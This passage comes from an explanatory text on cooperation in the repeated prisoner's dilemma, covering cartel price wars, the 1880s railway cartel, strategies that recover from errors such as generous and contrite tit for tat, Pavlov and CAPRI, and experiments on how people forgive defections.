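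At δ = 0.7, about a quarter of first moves were still defections, and people often defected later in games they had begun by cooperating, perhaps because they were guessing when the game would end. Just over half of the participants also cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which is pointless against grim trigger. Duffy and colleagues class this as a mistake, and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made it less often. Against a forgiving human partner, the same move could end a spiral.

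### Punishments that end by themselves

In the cases described so far, mutual defection lasted until somebody took a risk. Players can also agree in advance how long a punishment will last. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied firms in a cartel, a group that holds back output to keep prices high. Each firm sees its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. The price can fall because a member has secretly produced too much or because demand is weak, and no firm can observe demand directly.

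In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), firms settle on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, they restrict output. When the price falls below it, every firm switches for a fixed number of periods to the output it would choose if the game were played once, then returns to restricting output. To an outsider, the periods of higher output look like a price war.

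A small example shows why the punishment must be neither too short nor too long. Suppose two firms earn the usual payoffs as average monthly profits, with δ = 0.9. If both limit output, weak demand pushes the price below the trigger in 10% of months. If one secretly overproduces, the price falls below it in 60% of months. Cheating earns a firm 2 extra points that month and raises the chance of a price war by 50 percentage points.

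| Length of price war | Expected loss from cheating | Average profit if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.96 | Agreement fails |
| 4 months | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 months | 3.70 | 2.26 |
| Permanent | 4.74 | 2.05 |

A three-month punishment is slightly too short to deter cheating, because the expected loss is less than the 2 points gained. Four months is enough. Longer punishments also work, but accidental punishments happen about once in every ten months of cooperation, and longer ones reduce the firms' profits more. The averages give later months less weight, in line with δ. Firms can also have fewer wars by producing a little more than a monopoly would in normal times, which makes cheating less tempting.

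In this equilibrium, nobody ever cheats. The firms know that cheating would have been unprofitable, so they can infer that a low price reflects weak demand. They start a price war anyway, for two reasons that Green and Porter give. Once the others have raised their output, no single firm gains by holding back. And if firms ignored low prices, each could overproduce without triggering a price war, so restricting output would no longer be the best choice in normal times.

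In a price war of this kind, the firms all respond to the price at the same time and stop on schedule, whatever the others have done in the meantime. No firm's defection provokes another's, so the price war is not a defection spiral.

### The railway cartel

Green and Porter thought the model suited American rail freight in the 1880s. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried grain and other goods from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel, which was legal at the time, set official rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, describe the surviving records of weekly prices and tonnage, which cover 328 weeks.

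Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from a cartel to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain its prices and quantities, without any switching between collusion and price war. He rejected that hypothesis. He estimated that the cartel was cooperating in 246 of the 328 weeks, compared with the 203 implied by press reports at the time. His estimates correspond to roughly one price war a year, each lasting about ten weeks.

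Switching alone does not show what set off the wars. In a rival explanation, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argue that cheating is most tempting when demand is high now and likely to fall later, because the gain is then large compared with the future loss. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared the two theories on the same records and found some support for Green and Porter's, since unexpected changes in demand seemed to set off the wars. He also tested four measures of suspicious behaviour by individual railways, such as carrying an unusually large share of the traffic, and found little sign that such behaviour set off wars.

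Mariuzzo and Walsh replaced Ellison's estimated demand shocks with a direct measure. Traders in New York bought grain for future delivery, so the difference between the price they expected and the price that followed shows when traders were surprised. These surprises preceded the breakdowns. Predictable swings in demand, caused partly by the opening and closing of the Great Lakes to shipping, affected how much the railways charged above cost but did not start price wars.

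The evidence that outside shocks started the wars is fairly good, since two different measures agree. The evidence on why the railways reacted as they did is weaker. In Green and Porter's model, the members know that nobody has cheated. But prices would look much the same if a railway wrongly blamed a slump on a rival's secret discounts and cut its own rates in revenge, which would be a defection spiral started by a mistake. Distinguishing these explanations requires records of what the members believed. Levenstein used such records in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, a study of the American bromine industry between 1885 and 1914. She found that the participants' beliefs and expectations, and their ability to design rewards and punishments, were important to whether collusion succeeded.

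### Would the partners cancel the punishment?

In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin raised a difficulty that applies to both grim trigger and price wars. Suppose Ruth and Omar have each promised to stop driving forever if either of them skips a week, and Ruth skips. At δ = 0.9, they can now expect 10 points each, although 30 each is still available. If they can talk, they have every reason to drop the punishment and go back to sharing. But if Ruth expects this, she loses nothing by skipping. She can collect 5 points, apologise, and do it again. So the threat deters her only if she expects them to carry it out.

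Farrell and Maskin therefore asked which equilibria would survive such talks. An equilibrium fails their weaker test if the future it prescribes after one history is worse for both players than the future it prescribes after another. Grim trigger fails, and so does an equilibrium enforced by a price war that hurts every firm. Always defecting passes because it prescribes the same future after every history, so none is worse than another. A stronger test also compares an equilibrium with others that pass the weaker test, and it can rule out permanent defection.

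One explanation for why mutual defection lasts comes from Green and Porter's account of why firms go through with a price war. Firms that cancel this war should expect to cancel the next one too. Nothing would then restrain them from overproducing, so they could not return to the profits they hoped for. This argument depends on whether cancelling one punishment changes what the players expect of the next. They may stop cancelling if they see a reprieve as a precedent, but they will keep cancelling if they treat each one as an exception.

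Another answer is to choose a punishment that the victim would not want to cancel. If Ruth has to drive for a week while Omar stays at home, Omar gets 5 points instead of 3 and has no reason to let her off. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that in all five versions of their experiment where cooperation was an equilibrium, punishments could have been arranged so that no alternative was better for both players. Cooperation would then survive renegotiation under most definitions. So the objection counts against mutual punishment, but does not show that partners who talk cannot cooperate.

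Talking may not end mutual defection either. A neighbour who meant to exploit Ruth would also offer to start again, since such a neighbour has nothing to lose by offering. The offer works only if it raises her belief above the threshold. At δ = 0.9 a slightly credible promise could be enough, while at δ = 0.6 she would need to be much surer. An experiment by Gary Charness (2000) offers some evidence that talking can work. Players chose once between a safe option and one that paid more if both took it, and they settled on the better outcome when one of them could send a message first.

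The members of the Joint Executive Committee could legally meet and negotiate, and had a committee for that purpose, yet their price wars still lasted for weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that partners who can talk will always cancel a costly punishment.

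## Strategies that restore cooperation after a defection

Ruth and Omar have no date set in advance for ending retaliation, as a cartel can have for ending a price war, but each can follow a rule that leads back to sharing after a missed week. The rule has to restore sharing after an accidental miss without making it worthwhile to skip on purpose, and Omar usually can't tell whether a miss was accidental. In the examples, both neighbours use the same rule and choose at the same time, and Ruth misses round 3 because of a flat tyre. If both played tit-for-tat, they would take turns defecting from then on.

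### Forgiving by chance

Generous tit for tat is the reactive strategy (1, q), which forgives a defection with probability q. With q = 1/3, a quarrel of average length looks like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | C | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| Omar | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

Omar retaliates in round 4, Ruth retaliates in round 5, and Omar forgives her in round 6. A quarrel that begins with a misreading ends the same way, because whoever is due to retaliate next may forgive instead.

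Omar's move depends only on what Ruth did last week, so to find out whether skipping pays, she needs to compare three plans: always drive, skip every other week, or never drive. The earlier example of skipping one week and then driving again showed that Omar has to retaliate at least two-thirds of the time. In general, skipping every other week doesn't pay in a long relationship if her gain is no more than her expected loss the week after:

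T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

If she never drives, she gets T when Omar forgives and P when he doesn't. That doesn't pay if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The most that Omar can safely forgive is therefore

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)},

which is the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2. The table shows Ruth's average payoff per round.

| Omar forgives | She always drives | She skips every other week | She never drives |
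|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |

An occasional defector limits how often a generous player can forgive more than a constant defector does. But in the game with cost c and benefit b, both limits are 1 − c/b, the same condition as the r ≥ c/b derived earlier from a result of Lesigang and colleagues. A shorter relationship leaves less room for generosity. If the next round counts only δ times as much as the current one, the limit with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 falls to 1 − 2/(3δ). This is 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3.

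Molander claimed that some generosity is safe, and the limit of 1/3 specifies how much. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of reactive strategies that made errors, and a version of tit for tat that forgave about a third of defections eventually took over.

Omar can forgive more if he takes his own last move into account. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe "equalizer" strategies, against which every opponent earns the same in the long run. One of them forgives a third of Ruth's defections when Omar drove and two-thirds when he also stayed at home. Ruth then averages 3 points whatever she does, so she neither gains nor loses by exploiting him. If she never drives, Omar averages only half a point.

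Under tit for two tats, Omar stays at home only if Ruth has missed both of the last two weeks, so he doesn't retaliate after her flat tyre or a single misreading. But Ruth can then skip every other week, averaging 4 points to his 1.5. Because a lone defection goes unpunished, tit for two tats is not an equilibrium at any δ.

Even a partner who isn't looking for the loophole can fall into it. Suppose Ruth repeats her last move if it earned her 3 or 5 and changes it if it earned her 1 or 0, a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, show that the two rules can settle into this cycle:

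| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (win-stay, lose-shift) | D | D | D | C | D | D | D | C |
| Omar (tit for two tats) | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D |

Ruth's payoff averages 2.75 and Omar's 1.5, and a single accidental defection by Ruth is enough to start this cycle. Generous tit for tat avoids such cycles because it forgives at random, so nobody can time a defection for a week when it will be forgiven. Yi and colleagues point out that few people would accept a public policy that forgave offenders at random.

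### Accepting retaliation

Contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing. Defecting puts her in bad standing unless she was provoked, meaning that she was in good standing and the other player was not. The rule is to cooperate unless provoked.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
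| Ruth | C | D (bad standing) | C | C |
| Omar | C | C | D (good standing) | C |

The quarrel is over in two rounds, and each neighbour has got 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3.

In round 4 Ruth drives although she knows Omar will stay at home. She gets 0 that week and 3 the week after. If she stayed at home too, she would get 1, but she would still be in bad standing and would have to accept the 0 a week later. She has no reason to delay when δ is at least 1/3. Omar gets 5 by retaliating and 3 by letting her defection pass. Unlike a tit-for-tat partner, Ruth doesn't answer his retaliation, so cooperation resumes either way and he has no reason to hold back. As with tit for tat, neither player gains by skipping on purpose when δ is at least 2/3, so contrite tit for tat is then subgame perfect.

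Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that if players sometimes err, a modified tit for tat can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare newcomer with another rule can spread. Without errors, no deterministic rule has this property. Errors eventually produce every possible situation, so a newcomer who responds differently in any of them does worse. Unconditional defection is stable for the same reason, so the result doesn't show that cooperation will get started.

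Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations that started with a population of unconditional defectors and introduced random new rules, with T (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator) raised to 5.5. Contrite tit for tat or a close variant took over in 79 of 100 runs. Generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift do badly among defectors and need stricter rules to reduce the number of defectors first.

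Contrition fails when the error is one of perception. Suppose that in round 3 Ruth drives but Omar thinks she didn't.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | C | C | D | C | D |
| Omar | C | D | C | D | C |

As with tit for tat, the two players now remember different histories. Each believes it is in good standing, so neither is contrite, and they keep retaliating. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on how conflicting histories affect cooperation, describes the same deadlock in disputes where "each side thinks they are owed an apology".

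In a long run of alternating defections, only the player who defected first is in bad standing, but the last few rounds do not show who that was because both players' recent moves look alike. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that no rule with a fixed memory of past moves can reproduce contrite tit for tat. The players have to keep track of who started the defections, and a misread move makes them disagree about this.

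### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. The player doesn't need to track who was to blame for a defection.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | C | D | D | C | C |
| Omar | C | C | D | C | C |

Ruth gets 5 in round 3 and repeats her move, while Omar gets 0 and changes his. Both get 1 in round 4 and change their moves, so they cooperate again in round 5, two rounds after the slip. A misreading takes one round longer to repair. Omar defects in round 4, both defect in round 5, and both cooperate in round 6, although they still disagree about what happened in round 3.

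The weakness is that the punishment lasts only one round. Ruth gets 5 and then 1 by skipping, instead of 3 and 3, so she is deterred only if T + δP ≤ R + δR, which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough. If T were 4, any δ of at least 1/2 would be high enough. Someone who never drives also does well against Omar when he plays win-stay, lose-shift, because he cooperates again every second week. She averages 3 points, the same as if she had cooperated, and he averages 0.5.

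Boerlijst and colleagues describe Prudent Pavlov, a more cautious version of win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov). After a slip, both players defect for two rounds before they cooperate again. A deliberate defection then earns 5, 1 and 1 over three rounds instead of 3, 3 and 3, so it brings no gain when δ + δ² is at least 1, or δ is above about 0.62. Each player loses 2 points per accident to the extra round of punishment, but Prudent Pavlov still repairs misreadings.

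Both versions rely on the players defecting at the same time. When they take turns, as in the actual school run, win-stay, lose-shift no longer restores cooperation. Zagorsky and colleagues found that a rule they call Forgiver does restore it. Forgiver defects once after a defection and then cooperates, even if the other player has defected again. In the table, Ruth defects by mistake on turn 3.

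| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | C | C |

If two players both use win-stay, lose-shift, then after an error they defect on two turns out of three until another error happens. In Zagorsky and colleagues' noisy game, two such players average 106.5 points, barely more than two tit-for-tat players, while two Forgivers average 174.8.

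A player who always defects can exploit Forgiver, averaging 148.4 points while Forgiver loses 36.1. But Forgivers earn 174.8 from each other, so a few defectors can't spread among them. In a very long game with a 5% error rate, this holds only if cooperating gives the other player more than about 2.3 times what the cooperator gives up. In simulations from 10,000 random starting mixtures of 26 rules, a group led by Forgiver took over in 77% of runs when this ratio was three, but in only 33% when it was two.

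### Why the best remedy depends on the other players

In 1991 Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout held a computer tournament with noise. Tit for tat performed rather poorly, and programs did well if they cooperated more than their partners. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat did even better when they had. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

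Contrition repairs only a player's own slips, so it works best when the other players repair theirs. Suppose Omar is contrite and Ruth plays ordinary tit for tat. If Omar slips, he accepts her retaliation and the quarrel ends. If Ruth slips, he retaliates, she copies him, and the retaliation echoes back and forth, because he has done nothing to be contrite about. Generosity can end an echo whoever began it, but it also benefits every defector by leaving some defections unpunished.

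The best level of generosity also varies. Gevers's student paper, *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, gives Wu and Axelrod's figure as 10%. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, a player who forgives 10% of defections can expect 18 further defections between them, while one who forgives a third can expect four. But a player who always defects gains less from the 10% player, averaging 1.4 points instead of the 2.33 it gets from the more forgiving one. Gevers tested such rules, including some that forgave 60% of defections, on a simulated grid where players moved, reproduced and died when they ran out of energy. Greater hardship favoured more generosity, but contrition did best when errors or defectors were common.

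Knight and colleagues' noisy reruns of Axelrod's second tournament seem to contradict the 1991 result. With 1% noise, the winner cooperated in 61% of moves, slightly less than average, while tit for tat cooperated in 70%. Programs that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better. The difference is probably due to the opponents, since the 1980 entrants wrote their programs for a game without errors. Knight and colleagues note that many entrants would otherwise have included some way of forgiving or correcting errors. When opponents can't do this, a program can gain by cooperating a little less.

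Even without noise, the ranking depended on which strategies competed. When Knight and colleagues added a set of newer strategies to the original entries, two generous rules came first and third, Otto Borufsen's program second and tit for tat fourth. In a field of 272 strategies, computer-trained programs took most of the top places. Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. It reassesses its opponent every 25 moves and starts defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile. When noise was added to the large field, the best original entry came fifth at 1% noise and third at 5%. Knight and colleagues conclude that a player should be quick to retaliate in short games, generous in noisy ones, and ready to adjust to how cooperative the others are.

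### Telling accident from intent

Omar could also consider Ruth's past behaviour. If she has driven every Monday for a year, one missed week is more likely to be due to a flat tyre than a decision to stop driving. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program based on this idea, the Derived Belief Strategy. During the game, it learns rules that describe how the other player behaves, such as "always cooperates after we both cooperated". When a move breaks a rule that has held without exception, the program keeps playing as if the rule still held and checks the next few rounds. It treats the move as an accident if the odd behaviour stops, but adjusts to a change in the other player if the behaviour continues.

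Au and Nau took the idea from a British officer's account of First World War trench warfare. A salvo landed while soldiers on both sides were standing on their parapets, and a German climbed back up to shout an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British could believe him because the apology fitted how the German infantry had behaved before.

The program's patience loses it a few points when a partner really has turned hostile. Au and Nau found this worthwhile because cooperation is hard to recover after mutual defection sets in. Patience also helps when the program's own move goes wrong. A tit-for-tat partner retaliates once, and the program treats this as an accident and doesn't retaliate in turn.

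In a 2005 competition with 165 programs and a 10% chance of error on each move, the best version of Au and Nau's program came third. The two programs above it each led a team in which other entries deliberately gave them points. Au and Nau calculated that theirs would have won if teams had been limited to ten programs. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a later contest among 176 strategies, in which it came first with 5% noise and twelfth without noise.

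The method works best with partners whose behaviour is regular. If Ruth already skips one week in five for no clear reason, another missed week breaks no rule, so Omar learns little from it.

### Remembering more than one round

Several researchers have asked whether a fixed rule could repair errors without ever losing out to an exploiter. Yi and colleagues required that two players using the rule return to full cooperation as errors become rare, that no opponent repeatedly outscore it, and that it outscore an unconditional cooperator. No deterministic rule based only on the previous round meets all three criteria. Of the 65,536 based on the previous two rounds, four do, and only one of those also restores cooperation after both players make an error in the same round.

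A player using TFT-ATFT normally plays tit for tat. After making a mistake, she does the opposite of the other player's last move until both are cooperating again, or until the other has defected twice in a row while she cooperated. She needs to remember two rounds to notice her mistake, and she never has to judge the other player's motives.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched the rules that look back three rounds. About 4.3 trillion pass the three tests, or roughly one in four million. Among the ones with the fastest recovery, they picked out one that is easy to state and named it CAPRI after its instructions:

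- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after your own slip.
- Punish the other player's slip once.
- Recover cooperation if someone cooperates during mutual defection.
- Defect in all other cases.

CAPRI needs the third round of memory to tell who defected first. Suppose Omar defected two rounds ago and cooperated last round, while Ruth did the reverse. If Omar defected by mistake and Ruth then punished him, he should now cooperate. If he was punishing Ruth and she then defected again, he should defect. With only two rounds of memory, he has to treat both cases alike. If he cooperates in both, Ruth can defect every second round while he defects only every fourth, so she averages 3.25 points per round and he averages 2.

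Two other rules use a running total instead of a list of moves. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) describes one of them, cumulative reciprocity, in which a player defects only if the other's total defections exceed her own by more than a set allowance. With an allowance of 1, Omar does not retaliate for the flat tyre, but once Ruth is one defection ahead, he responds to each further defection with one of his own. However long they share the driving, she can never be more than two defections ahead of him.

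The newer rule, CORE, comes from *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Players keep a score that rises by one when both make the same move and falls by one when their moves differ. They cooperate only while the score is at its maximum, and a mismatch at the maximum resets it to zero. With a maximum of 2, an accidental defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection and then cooperation, as under Prudent Pavlov.

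A higher maximum makes the punishment longer. With cost c and benefit b, CORE is an equilibrium when the maximum is at least c/(b − c). When the benefit is only 1.2 times the cost, the maximum must be at least 5. Zhang and colleagues simulated populations at that ratio that could adopt any of the 65,536 two-round rules, and cooperation was low. Adding CORE with a maximum of 8 or more raised cooperation sharply. When 50 versions of CORE competed, those with a moderate maximum did best, because a low maximum deters too little defection and a high one increases the losses from every accident.

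The rules differ most when the error is a misreading. In the table, Omar misreads Ruth's cooperation as defection in round 3, and neither player makes another error.

| Rule | What follows |
|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat (1/3) | Two defections on average, then cooperation |
| Contrite tit for tat | Echo |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperation from round 6 |
| Prudent Pavlov | Cooperation from round 7 |
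| TFT-ATFT | Echo |
| CAPRI | Lock-in from round 7 |
| Cumulative reciprocity (allowance 1) | No defection |
| CORE (maximum 2) | Cooperation from round 7 |

CAPRI does worst after a misreading. Omar punishes a defection that never happened, and Ruth punishes him for what looks like a slip. He expected her to accept his punishment, so her reply fits none of the first four instructions and he defects by default. Two rounds later, both defect in every round until one of them cooperates by accident. Yi and colleagues note that a TFT-ATFT pair also recovers through a later slip, so their rule copes with misreadings only if misreadings are much rarer than slips. Cumulative reciprocity ignores the first misreading, but Omar's total for Ruth stays one too high. If he misreads her three times in the same direction, the echo begins.

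*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* finds that remembering more rounds helps cooperation mainly when the continuation probability, the chance that the players interact for another round, is high.

### Does forgiveness let defectors in?

Yi and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to strict tit for tat. While everyone cooperates, nobody can tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

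Forgiveness makes it easier for a defector to outscore the other players when some of them always cooperate. Suppose a fraction u of a large population always cooperates and everyone else plays tit for tat. A lone defector gets 5 points a round against the first group and about 1 against the second, while the other players get 3, so the defector outscores them once u is above 1/2. If the tit-for-tat players instead forgive a third of defections, the defector averages about 2.33 points a round against them and outscores the other players once u is above 1/4.

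Generous players can also do worse than unconditional cooperators. If Omar retaliates after Ruth's slip, he gains 2 points, but she then retaliates with probability 1 − q, and he loses 3 points if she does. If generous players forgive less than a third of defections, he does better by not retaliating. Unconditional cooperators then have an advantage among generous players and can spread without relying on chance. If generous players forgive exactly a third, the two strategies do equally well.

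Contrite tit for tat is safer from invasion by unconditional cooperators because its players gain by retaliating. When a contrite partner slips, a contrite player gets 5 points in the next round, whereas an unconditional cooperator gets 3. If players slip in 1% of rounds, the unconditional cooperator averages 0.02 points less per round, a small but consistent disadvantage. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* likewise finds that errors can make some kinds of conditional cooperation stable, provided the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

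Win-stay lose-shift, TFT-ATFT, CAPRI and CORE keep unconditional cooperators rare by exploiting them. If a player using one of these rules defects by mistake and the other goes on cooperating, the first player keeps defecting and earns 5 points a round. Cumulative reciprocity does not exploit unconditional cooperators. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, it slightly outperformed CORE when only those two rules were present. When unconditional cooperators were also present, they spread among the players using cumulative reciprocity, and CORE then took over by exploiting them.

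This protects cooperation but harms the most patient people in the population, and removing them altogether may not be necessary. In the group led by Forgiver, rules that soon come to cooperate unconditionally made up about 13% of the population when the benefit was three times the cost. They did well alongside Forgiver, but a small number of win-stay, lose-shift players exploited them and kept them from spreading further. Under Zagorsky and colleagues' payoffs, defecting in a mixture of Forgivers and unconditional cooperators would become advantageous only when unconditional cooperators reached about 24%.

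## What people and language models do after a defection

Most people have never heard of contrite tit for tat or CAPRI. When Ruth misses a Monday, Omar has to decide for himself whether to retaliate and, if he does, when to start driving again. In experiments that add errors to a repeated game, people face a similar choice many times, and researchers record what they choose.

### People who know that errors happen

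In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas at Harvard. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player between 3 and 8, so the ratio of benefit to cost ranged from 1.5 to 4. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds. Most people played around ten games, each with a new partner.

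In four versions of the game, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the final version of their partner's move, so they could not tell whether the partner had chosen it. Of two further versions, both with a ratio of 4, one had an error rate of 1/16 and the other had no errors. The table shows what people did in their last four games.

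| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |

The fourth column measures leniency. With errors and a ratio of at least 2, people let a first defection pass 63% to 77% of the time. Without errors they did so 42% of the time here, and as rarely as 13% in two earlier experiments that Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed. In a questionnaire afterwards, many players said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. (For the ratio of 1.5, the paper gives 17% in its text and 29% in a table.)

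The last column measures forgiveness, but it probably understates how willing people were to return to cooperation, because it counts every round after a retaliation, including those in which the partner was still defecting and a tit-for-tat player would have kept defecting too.

Leniency was much lower at a ratio of 1.5, and a short calculation shows why that game is different. An intended cooperation comes out as cooperation 7/8 of the time, and an intended defection does so 1/8 of the time, so a player's intention shifts the outcome by 3/4. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner therefore costs (3/4)c in this round. It brings back 7/8 × 3/4 × (3/4)b in the next, because the partner's reply can also go wrong and the game may end first. Cooperating pays when

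b/c ≥ 1/(7/8 × 3/4) = 1.52.

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, even strict tit for tat narrowly fails to deter defection, and Fudenberg and colleagues report that always defecting is the only equilibrium. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, the response strength needed to deter defection is 0.76, 0.61 and 0.38. A player who looked only at the partner's last move could therefore forgive up to 24%, 39% or 62% of defections and still deter them. People forgive a first defection more often than that at all three ratios.

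Some of that leniency is sound inference. At a ratio of 4 with one error in eight, about 77% of players seem to have followed a strategy that starts by cooperating, and 23% always defected. If a new partner defects in round 1, the chance that he is a cooperator who slipped is

(0.77 × 1/8) / (0.77 × 1/8 + 0.23 × 7/8) = 32%.

If the other player cooperated in round 1 and defects in round 2, the chance is 77%, and if he cooperated in the first two rounds, it is 96%. A fixed rate of forgiveness is therefore too generous early in a relationship and too strict later, which is one reason to consider more than the last move.

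Errors also changed when cooperation became common. In games without errors, it became common once cooperating was worthwhile for a player who gave their partner an even chance of cooperating. In this experiment, that point lies between benefit-to-cost ratios of 2 and 2.5. But cooperation rose most between 1.5 and 2, where it first becomes an equilibrium, going from 32% to 49%. The rise to 61% at 2.5 was smaller and only marginally significant.

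### The strategies people seemed to follow

Fudenberg and colleagues then tried to infer the strategies behind these choices. They listed 20 strategies, some from theory and some from what players said they had done. They calculated which mixture would make the recorded choices most likely, assuming that all players occasionally strayed from their own strategy. The table gives the estimates for the ratio of 4, and the last column shows what each strategy would have earned per game against the other players at an error rate of 1/8.

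| Strategy | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 | Points per game at 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 24% | 0% | 6% | 28.1 |
| Tit for tat | 14% | 4% | 7% | 29.0 |
| Tit for tat, punishing twice | 15% | 0% | 3% | 27.1 |
| Tit for two tats | 0% | 24% | 20% | 29.7 |
| Tit for two tats, punishing twice | 0% | 8% | 12% | 29.6 |
| Tit for three tats | 0% | 42% | 9% | 29.6 |
| Grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% | 24.0 |
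| Grim trigger after two bad rounds | 16% | 9% | 5% | 27.9 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds | 0% | 0% | 11% | 29.2 |
| Always defect | 7% | 5% | 23% | 21.0 |
| Tit for tat, but defecting first | 9% | 5% | 0% | 28.8 |

When the game included errors, the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating, and they also earned the most. Ordinary grim trigger earned about a fifth less than tit for two tats.

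The results nearly support tit for two tats, which the theory rules out because a partner can defect every other round unpunished. A player who opened with a defection and then played tit for two tats would have earned 29.73 points, against 29.67 for tit for two tats itself, but hardly anyone tried this. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such a strategy may not fit people's intuitions about cooperation. The gain was also only 0.2%, though at a ratio of 2 it was about 5% and people still did not use the strategy.

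Persistent defection is harder to explain. At a ratio of 4, a player who always defected earned nearly a third less than a lenient one, yet 23% of players seem to have done so. About 16% of players in that version defected in more than 85% of their rounds. Someone who defects nearly every time learns little about how others would repay cooperation, and errors make the evidence he does see harder to interpret. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation did not make these players more likely to cooperate in the next game. They resemble two neighbours in lock-in, except that they never seriously tried cooperating.

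Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that people were lenient mainly because they expected to earn more that way. Generosity does not seem to explain their leniency. After the games, players divided money between themselves and a stranger who could do nothing in return, and those who gave more were no more likely to leave a first defection unpunished.

### How far choices reveal a strategy

These shares are estimates and can mislead. In games without errors, an estimated 24% of players always cooperated, compared with none at an error rate of 1/16 and 6% at 1/8. It is unlikely that so many people would have kept cooperating no matter what the other player did. Conditional and unconditional cooperators behave the same way as long as both players cooperate, so the data can't distinguish them. Errors help researchers tell them apart because players then have to react to a defection.

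The method also cannot identify a strategy that is missing from the list. When Fudenberg and colleagues tested it on simulated players whose strategies they knew, it recovered the right shares, but all of those strategies were on the list. They also found that it misclassifies generous tit for tat as tit for three tats. When they added strategies that act at random, most of the leniency still appeared to come from players with longer memories. Strategies used by fewer than about 5% of players may go undetected, and the standard errors on the larger shares reach ten percentage points.

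A simpler test that doesn't rely on a list of strategies also supports the main result. Fudenberg and colleagues checked whether a player's move depended on what the partner had done two rounds earlier, after controlling for the last round and how cooperative the player generally was. They found a strong dependence at both error rates and no clear sign of it without errors. The finding that people look further back when accidents happen is therefore fairly secure, but the exact split between two tats and three is less certain.

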